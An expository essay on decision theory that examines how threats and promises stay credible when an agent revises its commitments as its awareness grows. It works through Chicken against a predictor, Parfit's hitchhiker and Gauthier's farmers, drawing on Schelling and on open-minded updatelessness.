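# Credibility of commitments by agents that revise them as their awareness grows

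## Commitment, unawareness and open-minded agents

A commitment is a policy that an agent adopts in advance to govern a later choice. The usual examples are threats and promises, as when a shopkeeper threatens to prosecute every thief or a borrower promises to repay a loan. Economists have studied since the 1950s how commitments change what other people do. More recent work in decision theory considers the fact that agents commit themselves before they have thought of everything that matters. An agent that reconsiders its policy whenever it thinks of something it had missed may get out of some foolish commitments, but other people may then stop believing its threats and promises.

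### Threats, promises and credibility

Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, defines a threat as a pledge to impose costs on an opponent who acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to provide benefits to an opponent who goes along with them. The maker bears a cost to carry out a threat that has failed or a promise that has succeeded. The maker therefore has a motive to back out when the pledge falls due, and the counterpart (the party whose behaviour the maker wants to influence) can usually see that motive in advance. A counterpart who expects the maker to back out has no reason to behave differently. A commitment is credible when the counterpart expects the maker to carry it out and acts differently because of that expectation. Sincerity alone does not make a commitment credible, since a shopkeeper may fully intend to prosecute thieves, but the threat has no effect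 if no thief believes it.

Deterrence is the use of a threat to keep someone from doing something. Suppose a shop's goods are worth $5 each and a prosecution costs the shopkeeper $200 in lost working time. Once a theft has happened, prosecuting would only lose her more money. But a would-be thief who is sure she would prosecute anyway leaves the goods alone, and she never has to spend the $200. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) wrote that such threats are distinctive because the person making one has no incentive to carry it out, before the event or after, but has a strong incentive to be bound to do so, since a threat that works never has to be carried out.

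Assurance is the use of a promise to persuade someone to do something that leaves them exposed to the promiser's later choice. A lender is exposed in this way because the borrower, once he has the money, would rather keep it. Schelling notes that textbooks list a "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. Although this right looks like a liability when a suit arrives, hardly anyone would have lent the corporation money without it.

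Deterrence also requires some assurance that people who comply won't be punished. A thief who expects the shopkeeper to accuse him whether he steals or not may as well steal. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, argues that the deterrent value of a threat is proportional to the probability of punishment after a provocation minus the probability of punishment without one. If the shopkeeper prosecutes nine thieves in ten but also accuses four honest customers in ten, the difference is 0.5, and she would deter more theft if she stopped accusing honest customers.

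Schelling argues that people can make a pledge believable, even when keeping it would hurt them, by voluntarily and irreversibly giving up their freedom of choice. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants the seller to believe he will not pay more than $16,000. Saying so achieves little, but he can make an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so he need only show the seller the bet. This works only if the buyer cannot escape the bet. Schelling warns that any loophole the threatened party can see weakens the threat, and he advises leaving as little room as possible for judgment or discretion when the time comes to act.

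### Uncertainty and unawareness

That advice seems sound as long as the person making the commitment has thought of everything relevant to it. It never occurred to the shopkeeper that some customers have dementia and will walk out with goods they do not know they are carrying, whatever threat she posts on the door. This is different from considering the possibility and judging it unlikely.

Game theorists call her condition unawareness, which Schipper (2014) describes as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. An unaware person cannot weigh all the possibilities, as a merely uncertain person can, because some have never occurred to her. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) uses the term "awareness state" for the set of propositions that an agent is currently aware of. Awareness growth enlarges that set, as when a player discovers a rule she had never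 heard of in the middle of a board game. It differs from learning that something one had already considered is true.

The difference matters because the standard theory of learning deals only with evidence. On that theory, Bayesian conditionalization, an agent that learns E changes its probability for any proposition X to

P(X and E) / P(E).

Richard Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* gives the example of someone guessing at the politics of a friend, Jan. The guesser first assigns a probability of 3/12 to Jan being a liberal, 2/12 to centrist and 7/12 to conservative. On learning that Jan is not a conservative, the guesser keeps the ratio between the other two, giving 3/5 to liberal and 2/5 to centrist. If the guesser instead acquires the concept of a leftist without learning anything about Jan, there is no evidence to condition on, and the original three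 possibilities already have all the probability.

Conditioning cannot repair this later either. Suppose an agent is certain of "X or Y", so that P(X or Y) = 1, and then conceives of a third possibility, Z, which excludes both. The probabilities of exclusive possibilities cannot add up to more than 1, so Z gets 0 if the agent keeps its old certainty. After any evidence E, the new probability of Z is P(Z and E) / P(E), and P(Z and E) cannot exceed P(Z), which is 0. Even if the agent watched Z happen, conditioning could not lead it to believe in Z. The agent needs a new prior (a starting assignment of probabilities) over the longer list of possibilities.

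A careful agent might reserve some probability for "something I have not thought of". Karni and Vierø (2014) model decision makers who do roughly this, anticipating discoveries that they cannot yet imagine. This precaution is sensible and may well make an agent slower to commit. But when the shopkeeper first thinks of customers with dementia, she still has to decide how much probability they should have had and which policy would have suited them, and she could not have decided this beforehand. As Pettigrew observes, an agent who considers a particular way her awareness might grow has already undergone that growth.

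### Updateless agents

An updateless agent would not need Schelling's bets to hold itself to a policy. It follows the policy that looks best from its prior, whatever it has since observed. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on an online forum, credits the idea to Wei Dai and defines the best policy as the mapping from observations to actions that the agent's prior beliefs rate highest. Most decision theories have the agent ask which act is best now. If the shopkeeper asks this after a theft, she lets the matter drop, because prosecuting costs her $200 and brings nothing back. An updateless shopkeeper asks which policy looked best before she knew whether anyone would steal. Suppose that without her threat thieves would take 100 items a year, worth $500, and that with it she expects them to take none. The threat looked much better, so if someone steals all the same, she prosecutes,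 even though she now loses $200 by doing so. She acts as if she had made every commitment that she would have wanted to make. Standard game theory rules out outcomes that rest on such threats, on the ground that carrying them out would be irrational when the time came, but updateless reasoning allows them. Macé and colleagues treat updatelessness as a mode of planning, of which updateless decision theory is one specific version.

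### What to do when awareness grows

An updateless agent's decisions can only be as good as its prior, which may leave things out. Macé and colleagues are concerned with advanced AI systems, which might fix their bargaining policies early, under pressure to commit before a rival does. At that point, they might not have conceived of some ideas, such as other parties' notions of fairness. What should such a system do when it later becomes aware of an idea it had missed?

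Macé and colleagues distinguish two kinds of updateless agent. A closed-minded agent ignores the growth in its awareness and follows its original plan. This makes it consistent over time, but they consider it clearly undesirable when the prior omitted something important. The closed-minded shopkeeper, for instance, keeps prosecuting people whom no threat could have deterred. If a newly discovered rule makes the planned action impossible, the agent has to do something else, perhaps follow the nearest policy that it can still carry out.

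An open-minded agent revises its prior when its awareness grows, then re-evaluates its commitment using the revised prior. Roughly, it follows the policy it now thinks it should have adopted at the outset. Macé and colleagues call the moment from whose viewpoint the agent went updateless "time 0". They say an agent has open-minded priors if, each time its awareness grows, it replaces its prior with the one it now thinks it should have held at time 0 over everything it can now conceive of. The agent cannot change its past actions, so it chooses only among policies consistent with them.

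Suppose the shopkeeper cannot tell a confused customer from a deliberate thief, so she must prosecute everyone or no one. Suppose also that only her money counts. If n confused customers walk out with goods each year, prosecuting everyone costs her $200 × n and prevents $500 of deliberate theft, so the threat pays as long as n is below 2.5. An open-minded shopkeeper who now thinks she should have expected one such customer a year keeps her policy, as a closed-minded one would. If she thinks she should have expected four, she drops it.

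This differs from simply changing one's mind in response to events. A theft from a shop that prosecutes everyone is strong evidence that the person was confused, which would give an ordinary reasoner even more reason to let him go. The open-minded shopkeeper sets that evidence aside. She learns from the theft only that customers might be confused, and asks how likely she should have thought this was before anyone walked in. She therefore keeps her commitment after bad news of a kind she had already conceived of, and reconsiders it only when she becomes aware of a new possibility.

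### Where the new prior comes from

Whether she should keep the threat then depends on how many confused customers she should have expected, and there is little agreement on how to set that number. The principle of indifference gives each hypothesis equal probability. Applied crudely, it would have her expect as many confused customers as deliberate thieves, a hundred a year, and abandon the threat at once. If she instead considered how common dementia is in the neighbourhood, she might expect one or two and keep the threat. Macé and colleagues call their own use of indifference unrealistic and think it better to reason about the processes that produce different kinds of counterpart. They would like an agent to have principles for assigning priors to any awareness state, but they do not specify these principles and allow that they may change on reflection.

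The best-known formal constraint is reverse Bayesianism, from Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, on which an agent keeps the relative probabilities of the possibilities it already knew, though this leaves open how much the new one should get and Pettigrew rejects it as a general rule. Pettigrew's own conclusion is more permissive. He takes six arguments for conditionalization and tries to extend them to awareness growth, and they end up supporting anything from no constraint at all to an implausibly strict one. He does think that people tend to abandon a prior when they realise that, had they known of the new possibility from the start, they would have begun with different probabilities. This comes very close to open-minded priors, with one difference that seems to me — 

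and presumably would seem to any counterpart — to matter a good deal. Macé and colleagues write of the prior that the agent *should* have held, whereas Pettigrew treats the loss of a prior's authority as a matter of description, with no norm to say when it ought to happen. If he is right, two reasonable agents could make the same discovery and revise differently, and neither would be making a mistake.

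A later essay, *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, allows more revision. It argues that people are still finding out which prior is correct, so a decision maker should be able to change its initial prior as it learns more about this. One reader objected in the comments that nobody can tell in advance which changes of prior are safe, and that any change gives up some of the strategic gain from not updating. Macé and colleagues set this unresolved dispute aside by treating a theory of priors as an input to their model, and an analysis of credibility can likewise take the revised prior as given.

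The remaining question is what others can rely on when an open-minded agent makes a revisable commitment, one that it will reconsider whenever its awareness grows. In Schelling's example, the seller could infer the buyer's commitment from the bet, and a lender can infer the borrower's from the contract. When an open-minded agent commits, however, both parties may be unable to name the discovery that would undo the commitment.

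## A threat that fails when the other side predicts its revision

Macé and colleagues' main example removes half of that difficulty. Alice, who makes the commitment, cannot name the discovery that would undo it, but her counterpart can name it and can also trigger it by doing what Alice's threat was meant to prevent.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each must either swerve or dare (drive on). Each would most like to dare while the other swerves, and would rather swerve than crash. Alice's opponent is a predictor, an agent that foresees her whole policy without error and normally picks its best response to it. The predictor moves first, and Alice sees its move before making hers. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if they crash. The case where both swerve can be ignored, because Alice does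 better by daring once she sees that the predictor has swerved.

Once the predictor has dared, Alice loses 10 if she dares back but only 1 if she swerves. But a predictor that expects her to dare back will swerve, which gives her her best outcome. Her policy of always daring is therefore a threat in Schelling's sense. Alice is updateless, and as long as she thinks every predictor responds to her policy this way, always daring looks best from the start of the game (time 0).

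### If Alice knows about both kinds of predictor

Some predictors might dare no matter what Alice's policy is. Macé and colleagues call these predictors "crazy" and those that respond to her policy "normal". A crazy predictor might dare by mistake, because it wrongly expects Alice to swerve, or because it likes crashing. For a model of how evolution might produce such tastes, they cite Abreu and Sethi, who try to explain in *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining* why bargainers who depart from rationality exist, assuming that being rational has a disadvantage. Macé and colleagues accept that a crazy driver may be quite unlikely in Chicken. They have in mind richer bargaining problems, where the agent might be surprised by a counterpart that has committed itself because of a fairness principle the agent had never conceived of.

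Suppose for now that Alice is aware of both types but cannot tell which one she is facing. Let p be her prior probability that the predictor is crazy. If her policy is to dare back, the normal predictor swerves and the crazy one crashes into her, so the policy is worth

(1 − p) × 0 + p × (−10) = −10p.

If her policy is to swerve when the predictor dares, the normal predictor foresees this and dares, and the crazy one always dares, so she gets −1 either way. Swerving is strictly better when −1 > −10p, that is, when p > 1/10.

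Being willing to swerve raises Alice's payoff by 9 against a crazy predictor, since she loses 1 instead of 10. It lowers her payoff by 1 against a normal predictor, which would otherwise have swerved, and it does so only because the predictor can see that she is willing. The gain outweighs the loss when 9p > 1 − p, which again gives p > 1/10.

### If the crazy predictor has never occurred to her

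Now suppose that Alice starts the game unaware of the crazy type. She thinks that every predictor is normal and is certain that a policy of always daring will make it swerve. Macé and colleagues assume that if she nevertheless sees the predictor dare, the possibility of a crazy predictor occurs to her. Alice's position in the game then depends on what she can conceive of as well as on what she has seen, which gives three histories:

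- h1: the predictor has swerved, and Alice is aware only of the normal type.
- h2: the predictor has dared, and Alice is aware only of the normal type.
- h3: the predictor has dared, and Alice is aware of both types.

A policy now needs three letters, one for each history. Under the policy ddd, Alice dares at all three. Under dds, she dares at h1 and h2 but swerves at h3, once she is aware of the crazy type. At the start she can picture h1 and h2, but she cannot picture h3 until she reaches it. She never reaches h2, because daring takes her straight to h3.

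The example's formal framework comes from *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2012), where a strategy lists what a player would do in every situation she might reach, as the modeller sees the game. The paper remarks that a player does not necessarily "own" her full strategy at the beginning, since she may be unaware of some of those situations. Alice could sincerely announce that she will dare whatever happens, having gone through every case she can think of, and her announcement would contain no information about the third letter. The predictor foresees that letter, so it knows Alice's strategy better than she does.

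Suppose that at h3 an open-minded Alice decides she should have given the crazy type a probability of 0.2 at time 0. She reviews her policy using that number:

| Policy | Against the normal type (0.8) | Against the crazy type (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ddd (always dare) | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| dds (swerve once aware) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Alice therefore swerves. The normal predictor has foreseen this, so it dares. Its dare makes her aware of the crazy type, and she swerves as it expected. The crazy predictor dares in any case. Alice's threat deters neither type, even though she meant it when the game began.

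Over a hundred such games, twenty against crazy predictors and eighty against normal ones, the open-minded Alice loses 100 in total. A closed-minded Alice, who sticks to ddd, loses 200, all of it in crashes with the twenty crazy predictors. She gets her way with all eighty normal predictors, while the open-minded Alice gets her way with none of them because nobody believes her threat. The open-minded Alice therefore loses 80 more than the closed-minded one against normal predictors, but 180 less against crazy ones.

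The result changes if Alice's revised prior p is below 1/10. With p = 0.05, for example, always daring is worth −0.5, which is better than −1, so she keeps her original policy after reviewing it. The normal predictor foresees this too, and swerves. An open-minded agent's threat can thus be fully credible even though the agent will reconsider it. Only crazy predictors then dare, so a dare proves that Alice is facing one, and she drives into the crash anyway. An agent that chose the best act only after seeing the dare would compare −10 with −1 and swerve, however small p was, so it could never deter a normal predictor.

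Whether Alice keeps her threat then depends on the probability she assigns to the predictor being crazy, which she will choose only after a discovery she has not yet made. At 1/2, always daring would be worth −5 and she would abandon the threat, while at 1/50 she would keep it. If Pettigrew is right that reasonable agents can choose different probabilities, a normal predictor would dare against an agent who will choose 1/2 and swerve against one who will choose 1/50. The probability she chooses may also be inaccurate. If Alice settles on 1/5 when only 1 predictor in 50 is crazy, she loses 1 in every game, while a closed-minded Alice would lose 0.2 on average.

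### Imitating the crazy type

The normal predictor gets its way by doing what a crazy one would do. This tactic is well known in the economics of bargaining. *Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020) surveys models in which each bargainer has some chance of being a "commitment type" who always demands a fixed share and never accepts less. Bargainers who are free to compromise imitate these stubborn types to look tough.

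In those models, even a very small chance that a bargainer is truly stubborn can be enough, because that chance rises the longer she holds out. Let z be the initial probability that she is a commitment type, who never gives in, and F(t) the probability that she gives in by time t. If she is still holding out at t, the probability that she is a commitment type is z / (1 − F(t)). For example, if z is 1% and nine bargainers in ten would have given in by t, this probability is 0.01 / 0.1, or 10%. Eventually the other side becomes sure that she will never give in, and concedes.

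Alice moves only once, and nothing comparable can happen to her beliefs. When her policy is dds, both types dare, so she can't tell from a dare which type she faces. The normal predictor depends entirely on the prior she adopts at h3, which has to be above 1/10. Unlike the bargainers in the models Fanning and Wolitzky describe, Alice also doesn't know from the outset that stubborn types exist, so the predictor's dare has to give her the idea of a crazy predictor as well as imitate one.

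Alice would still give way if she asked herself why the predictor dared. Heifetz and colleagues argue that a player should ask this kind of question. When an opponent makes her aware of something, they find it implausible that she would dismiss this as an accident, and they think she should try to explain the opponent's choice and predict what it will do next. If Alice does so with p = 0.2, she realises that a normal predictor would also have dared, given how she is about to act. The odds are therefore still four to one that her opponent is normal and would have swerved for a driver who dared back. But judged from time 0, a policy of daring back leads to a crash in one game out of five, so it is still worth −2, against −1 for giving way. Alice therefore still thinks it right to give way, even though she can see that her opponent is probably an imitator.

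A weaker point in the example is the assumption that a dare makes Alice think of crazy predictors in particular. As Macé and colleagues note, she might instead suspect that the predictor had really swerved and she had misperceived it, so she would have no reason to swerve. Heifetz and colleagues give an example in which the outcome depends on which possibility comes to mind. An expert who faces a heavy penalty for lying advises a decision maker to adopt a policy that makes no sense to her, because she is unaware of the circumstances that would justify it. If she remains unaware of them, she concludes that the expert has acted irrationally and ignores the advice. If she thinks of the right possibility, she follows the advice. If she thinks of a wrong one, in which the expert's interests are opposed to hers, she ignores it. A surprise therefore does not determine what the surprised person will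 think of next. In Chicken, the predictor is assumed to predict perfectly, and so knows in advance which idea will come to Alice and what she will do about it. Less capable counterparts might not know this, and promises may fare differently from threats.

### Exploitability by awareness growth

Macé and colleagues base a definition on the normal predictor's success. An agent is exploitable by awareness growth if its way of choosing policies meets two conditions in some decision problem with adversaries, for some priors and some type of adversary. First, the adversary's best policy increases the agent's awareness. Second, against this type of adversary, the policies the agent considers best after the discovery have a strictly lower expected value than those it considered best before, using the agent's new beliefs for both.

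With p = 0.2, Alice meets both conditions. The normal predictor does best by daring, which makes her aware of the crazy type. Against that predictor, her new policy dds gets −1, whereas her old policy ddd would have got 0.

The second condition depends only on how Alice does against the type that exploits her, not on how common that type is, so a policy can be exploitable and still be the best one available. Her −1 against normal predictors counts as exploitation even though the same policy saves her 9 against each crazy one. The definition also applies to an agent's way of choosing policies, not to a single game. An open-minded agent that settles on p = 0.05 loses nothing to the normal predictor, but its way of choosing policies would have been exploitable under another prior.

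A policy is ex-ante optimal if it has the highest expected value as judged from time 0, using the prior that the agent now thinks it should have had. The Chicken example shows that an agent cannot always be both ex-ante optimal and unexploitable. When p is above 1/10, the only ex-ante optimal policy is dds, which the normal predictor exploits. The only unexploitable policy consistent with Alice's original updateless plan is ddd. Macé and colleagues describe roughly when such conflicts arise. An adversary must be able to make the agent aware of something that changes its mind in the adversary's favour. The change must hurt the agent in the cases where the adversary does this, but still be worth making over all possible cases taken together.

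### Two versions of open-mindedness

An agent has to give up one of the two properties, and Macé and colleagues define a version of open-mindedness for each choice. The open-minded Alice in the example uses ex-ante optimal open-minded updatelessness (EA-OMU), which means she follows the policy that is best according to her revised prior, even if this makes her exploitable.

The alternative is unexploitable open-minded updatelessness, or UE-OMU. A UE-OMU agent behaves the same way unless revising its policy would make it exploitable. In that case, it keeps a policy it found acceptable before the discovery. It can still revise its plans when no adversary gains from the change. For example, if it planned a route home and then discovers a road it had never heard of, it can take the new road. In the Chicken game, however, it must follow ddd, as a closed-minded agent would. The normal predictor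 foresees this and swerves, so the threat is credible again.

Macé and colleagues prefer EA-OMU because they think UE-OMU gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. If Alice uses UE-OMU, she can end up following a policy that she considers worse than another she could have followed. She cannot count on remaining unaware of this, because any crazy predictor she meets will dare, which will make her aware of its type.

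Their case looks stronger still at higher values of p. Suppose Alice comes to think that she should have expected 99 predictors in 100 to be crazy. Revising would still let the hundredth exploit her, so under UE-OMU she would keep daring, at an expected value of −9.9, when swerving would get her −1. It is hard to see why anyone would accept nearly certain crashes to keep a threat credible to an opponent they will hardly ever meet. The choice is much closer just above the threshold. At p = 0.11, daring is worth −1.1 and swerving −1, so by revising Alice gains 0.1 but gives up a threat that works on 89 predictors in 100. A small error in her revised prior would be enough to make revising the worse policy.

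### Dagon's objection

In the comments on the post, a reader called Dagon objected to the whole approach. Dagon argued that commitment races, in which agents hurry to commit before their rivals do, are adversarial, and that any means of revoking a commitment gives up value in the usual version of Chicken. If Alice is confident she is moving first against a rational opponent, she should commit to daring. Being able to back out can only hurt her, because an opponent that commits in the meantime will make her swerve. Dagon thought this conclusion fails only if the opponent might be irrational, which changes the game a great deal.

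Macé and colleagues answered that a crazy predictor need not be irrational, since it might simply have unusual preferences, and that a theory of commitment should be able to handle irrational opponents anyway. On the main point, they denied that Alice gives up expected value in the sense that matters. By acting on her revised prior, she defers to a version of herself that is aware of more. They granted that she becomes exploitable and so, with some probability, does give up value to exploiters. Elsewhere in the same discussion they compared her with an Alice who had known about crazy predictors from the start. That Alice would also have chosen to swerve, and normal predictors would also have taken advantage of it, so they did not see how open-mindedness had made anything worse. (Another reader, Daniel Kokotajlo, doubted that this would stop agents from racing to influence what others become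 aware of.)

Dagon was not persuaded, and replied that the model leaves out the actual proportions of normal and crazy opponents, and that Alice loses value against the normal ones if she gives the crazy ones too much weight. Dagon added that a crazy opponent is interchangeable with a normal one that committed first.

The comparison with a fully aware Alice is a good defence of revising. With p = 0.2, her policy would have been to swerve, so she would have had no credible threat to lose. The open-minded Alice ends up in the same position, and if she accepts the revised prior, she can hardly regret acting on it. Dagon's claim about *any* power to revoke is also too strong. At p = 0.05, Alice is just as free to revise her policy, but the predictor foresees that she won't, so the freedom does her no harm.

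But none of this makes the threat credible when p is above 1/10. The reply is that normal predictors will dare and Alice should accept this. Like an open-minded agent, a fully aware agent with the same prior could not have deterred anyone. Dagon's point about proportions still stands, because the defence depends on the revised prior being accurate. If Alice overestimates the number of crazy predictors, she gives up a threat that would have worked on nearly everyone.

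Dagon hinted at a solution in which a normal opponent treats Alice's policy as a commitment even though she would give way to a crazy one. This policy would be worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2, which is better than −1 or −2. Alice cannot follow it in this game because both kinds of predictor have done the same thing by the time she chooses, so she cannot tell them apart.

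## Whether revision weakens threats and promises alike

Alice's opponent in Chicken knew exactly what she would do, but most counterparts can only guess. How far revision weakens a commitment therefore depends on how readily its maker would abandon it and on how much doubt the counterpart can tolerate before it stops relying on the commitment. A maker may reconsider a promise often but rarely break it, and a counterpart may keep relying on a commitment that it half expects to fail.

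### What it takes to break a promise

In a well-known case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a hitchhiker is stranded in a desert. A driver will take her to town if she promises to pay him when they arrive. He is good at telling whether people mean what they say, and he drives on if he thinks she won't pay. Once she is in town, though, she has nothing to gain from paying.

The version below adds awareness growth and uses illustrative numbers. Rescue is worth 1,000 to the hitchhiker, and the payment costs her 100. At the roadside she takes for granted that every driver wants to be paid. A policy of paying is therefore worth 900, while a policy of refusing is worth 0 because nobody would pick her up. She sincerely promises to pay.

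In town she hears for the first time of drivers who patrol the road and rescue anyone they find, whether or not they expect money. Let e be the probability that she now thinks she should have given, back at the roadside, to her driver being one of these. Both kinds of driver rescue a hitchhiker who will pay, so paying is still worth 900. If her policy is to refuse, only a patrol driver rescues her, and the policy is worth 1,000e. An open-minded hitchhiker therefore pays unless e is above 0.9. In general, if rescue is worth R and the payment costs c, she keeps her promise as long as

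e < 1 − c/R.

So an agent can reopen a promise without breaking it. Someone who asked only what was best for her now would keep the 100 whatever e was, because she is already safe. The open-minded hitchhiker instead asks what she should have planned at the roadside, when her rescue was still at stake. If she settles on e = 0.5, she finds that refusing would have been worth only 500, so she pays, and the driver loses nothing from her reconsidering.

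Alice's threat was much more fragile than the hitchhiker's promise because of the payoffs. Both commitments can be undermined by the same kind of discovery, that some counterparts would have acted the same way whatever the agent's policy was, since crazy predictors dare regardless and patrol drivers help regardless. Alice gave up her threat once her revised prior passed 1/10, which is her loss from swerving divided by her loss from a crash. If her loss from a crash were 1.25 instead of 10, she would keep her threat up to a probability of 0.8. If the driver had asked for 950, the hitchhiker would break her promise at any e above 0.05.

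Threats and promises do differ in who wants the discovery to happen. A normal predictor gains by giving Alice the idea of crazy predictors. The driver loses if his passenger thinks of patrols, so he has good reason not to mention them. This gives promises some protection, though not against accidental discovery or third parties who raise the idea.

### How much doubt the counterpart can bear

Let q be the probability the counterpart assigns to the maker abandoning the commitment when it falls due. The counterpart can have this doubt even if they believe the maker is sincere. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, remarks that nations have made threats sincerely and then changed their minds at the critical moment. The counterpart also need not be certain that the maker will follow through. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, describes the threatener's task as making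 the threat sufficiently plausible to the victim.

How plausible is sufficient depends on the victim's payoffs. Assume that Chicken is symmetric, so that the predictor gets 0 if it dares and Alice swerves, −1 if it swerves and she dares, and −10 if they crash. Assume also that it no longer foresees her choice and can only estimate q. Swerving gives it −1. Daring gives it 0 if she abandons her threat and −10 if she doesn't, so on average −10(1 − q). It prefers to swerve as long as

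−1 > −10(1 − q), that is, q < 0.9.

Alice's threat therefore deters a predictor that thinks she will probably back down, as long as it gives her slightly more than one chance in ten of following through.

Suppose the driver in the hitchhiker case spends 20 on the detour to earn 100. He expects 100(1 − q) from helping, which exceeds 20 when q is below 0.8.

A single formula covers both cases. Let K be how much better off the counterpart is for having relied on the commitment if the maker keeps it, and B how much worse off if the maker abandons it. Relying is worthwhile when (1 − q)K > qB, or

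q < K / (K + B).

In Chicken, K is 9 because the predictor swerves but avoids a crash, and B is 1 because it swerves for nothing. For the driver, K is 80 and B is 20. The threat works under more doubt than the promise here, but only because of these payoffs. A driver who was going to town anyway and loses only 2 by making the detour would rely on the same promise up to q = 0.98. A thief who would gain $5, or lose $5 overall if the shopkeeper prosecutes, ignores her threat once q passes 0.5.

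In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) derives the condition for threats in another form. If the counterpart gets 0 by complying, 1 by defying the threat unpunished and −X if punished, the threat works when the chance of punishment is above 1/(1 + X). In Chicken, X is 9, so the threshold is again one in ten.

A promise must be carried out when it works and a threat when it fails, so, Schelling adds, promising more than necessary is a waste, whereas an excessive threat does its maker no harm if the other side complies. A threatener can therefore raise the stakes to overcome doubt, but this partly defeats itself if she revises, because higher stakes also make her readier to abandon the threat. If each driver lost 20 in a crash, the predictor would swerve for any q up to 0.95, but Alice would abandon the threat once her revised prior passed 1/20. Likewise, if the hitchhiker offered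 200, she would persuade a driver with doubts up to 0.9, but she would then break her word at e above 0.8.

Some chance of not being punished can even suit the threatener. Schelling considers a threat that may fail for reasons beyond the maker's control, for example because this particular opponent has unusual preferences. The maker should then threaten only a *probability* of punishment, the smallest one that still deters. Macé and colleagues' example includes only policies that dare or swerve for certain, but suppose Alice could let a random device decide, with slightly more than one chance in ten of daring back. Normal predictors would swerve. If one predictor in five is crazy, her policy is worth about

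0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × (−1)) = −0.38,

which is much better than the −1 she gets by always swerving or the −2 she gets by always daring. An open-minded Alice with such a device would go on deterring normal predictors until her revised prior reached about 0.53.

This works only if the predictor can foresee the odds but not the draw. If it could foresee the draw, it would dare whenever she was going to draw "swerve", and her policy would be worth about −1.1. Awareness growth also creates doubt that is much harder to adjust than a random device, because nobody sets the odds of a discovery that nobody on the maker's side has yet imagined.

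### Gauthier on keeping promises and carrying out threats

All of this assumes that a rational agent could pay the driver, or drive into the crash, when doing so no longer benefits her. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) argues that this assumption is much easier to defend for promises, which he calls assurances, than for threats.

Gauthier's main example is a farmer whose crops ripen a week before her neighbour's. The neighbour will help with her harvest if he expects her to help with his. She is about to retire to Florida, so she has no reputation to protect, and once he has helped her she gains nothing by helping him. If she always does what is best at the time, and he can tell, she harvests alone. Gauthier concludes that this is a poor way to deliberate. He thinks we should judge a method of deliberation by the actions it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance, as well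 as by those it recommends.

Gauthier doesn't want people to keep every promise. He imagines someone who promises to meet an acquaintance the next day come what may, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview. He calls an assurance foolish if its maker could have expected to do better by giving none. In his view, she should keep it only if, when the time comes, she expects keeping it to leave her better off than if she had never given it.

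Gauthier's rule compares keeping an assurance with never having given one, so it can require an agent to keep an assurance she gave by mistake. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something she values more highly, and realises after receiving it that the seller would have taken $50. Her offer was a mistake, but she is still better off paying than if she had made no offer, so she pays. If she felt free to renege on any offer that later seemed excessive, a seller who knew this would not deal with her. An open-minded buyer who had never thought of haggling would also pay. She cannot take back her offer, so she can choose only between a policy of honouring it and one of not honouring it, and a seller who foresaw the second would have kept his goods.

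Unlike an assurance, a threat can be impossible to make sincerely under the rule for assurances. In another of Gauthier's examples, two farmers share the upkeep of a lane. The farmer further along decides to stop contributing because he reasons that the other will have to maintain her stretch anyway. She threatens to let it go to ruin. If he stops all the same, carrying out the threat leaves her with no usable lane. Had she made no threat, she would have had a usable lane that she maintained alone. By the rule for assurances, her threat has proved foolish and she should not carry it out. Since she can see this beforehand, she cannot sincerely make it.

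The reason is that the farmer has to decide whether to repay her neighbour's help only if her promise has worked, whereas she has to decide whether to ruin the lane only if her threat has failed. By then she knows that making the threat did her no good.

Gauthier once defended deterrence by arguing that if it was rational to make a threat, it is rational to carry it out. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, recalls a case he used against that sort of view. Two people live on a desert island, and each can see the other's dispositions. One regularly threatens to set off a bomb, hoping to enslave the other. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. Gauthier's earlier view implies that it is rational to ignore this threat too, and die. Gauthier at first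 accepted this conclusion but later revised his theory.

Open-mindedness only partly protects the islander. If he had never conceived of such a lapse, he can now add it to his prior. But if he thinks he should have considered it extremely unlikely, ignoring all threats may still look like the best policy from the outset, in which case he ignores this one and dies over a coconut.

Gauthier's revised rule also has a drawback, which he illustrates with a risky assurance. Suppose that exchanging help with the neighbour has a 0.8 chance of being worth 8 to the farmer and a 0.2 chance of being worth 0, and that she gets 5 if he doesn't help. If she promises to return his help and always does so, her expected payoff is 6.4. But if she is unlucky, keeping the promise leaves her with 0, which is worse than the 5 she would have had without making it, so on Gauthier's rule she breaks it. The neighbour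 gets 10 if she keeps her promise, 0 if she breaks it and 9 if he never helps. He therefore expects only 8 from helping, and refuses. He would have accepted a probability q of up to 0.1 that she breaks her promise, but here q is 0.2.

Gauthier makes room for some sincere threats by letting people assess whole policies. A firm that always retaliates against price-cutting may lose money on a particular occasion and still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. Similarly, Alice could never sincerely threaten to dare under the rule for single threats. But over a hundred games, only one of them against a crazy predictor, she loses 10 in total by always daring and would have lost 100 by always swerving, so she can rationally go through with the one crash. If she lost 1,000 in a crash, however, a single crash would outweigh everything she could gain from the policy. Gauthier calls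 such threats apocalyptic and says that a rational agent cannot sincerely make them, even when failure is so unlikely that they look worthwhile beforehand.

MacIntosh (2022) rejects the contrast between assurances and threats. MacIntosh argues that Gauthier's theories, including the earlier one, ultimately justify the same actions as the orthodox view and so make neither assurances nor threats rational. The correct theory, in MacIntosh's view, would make both rational.

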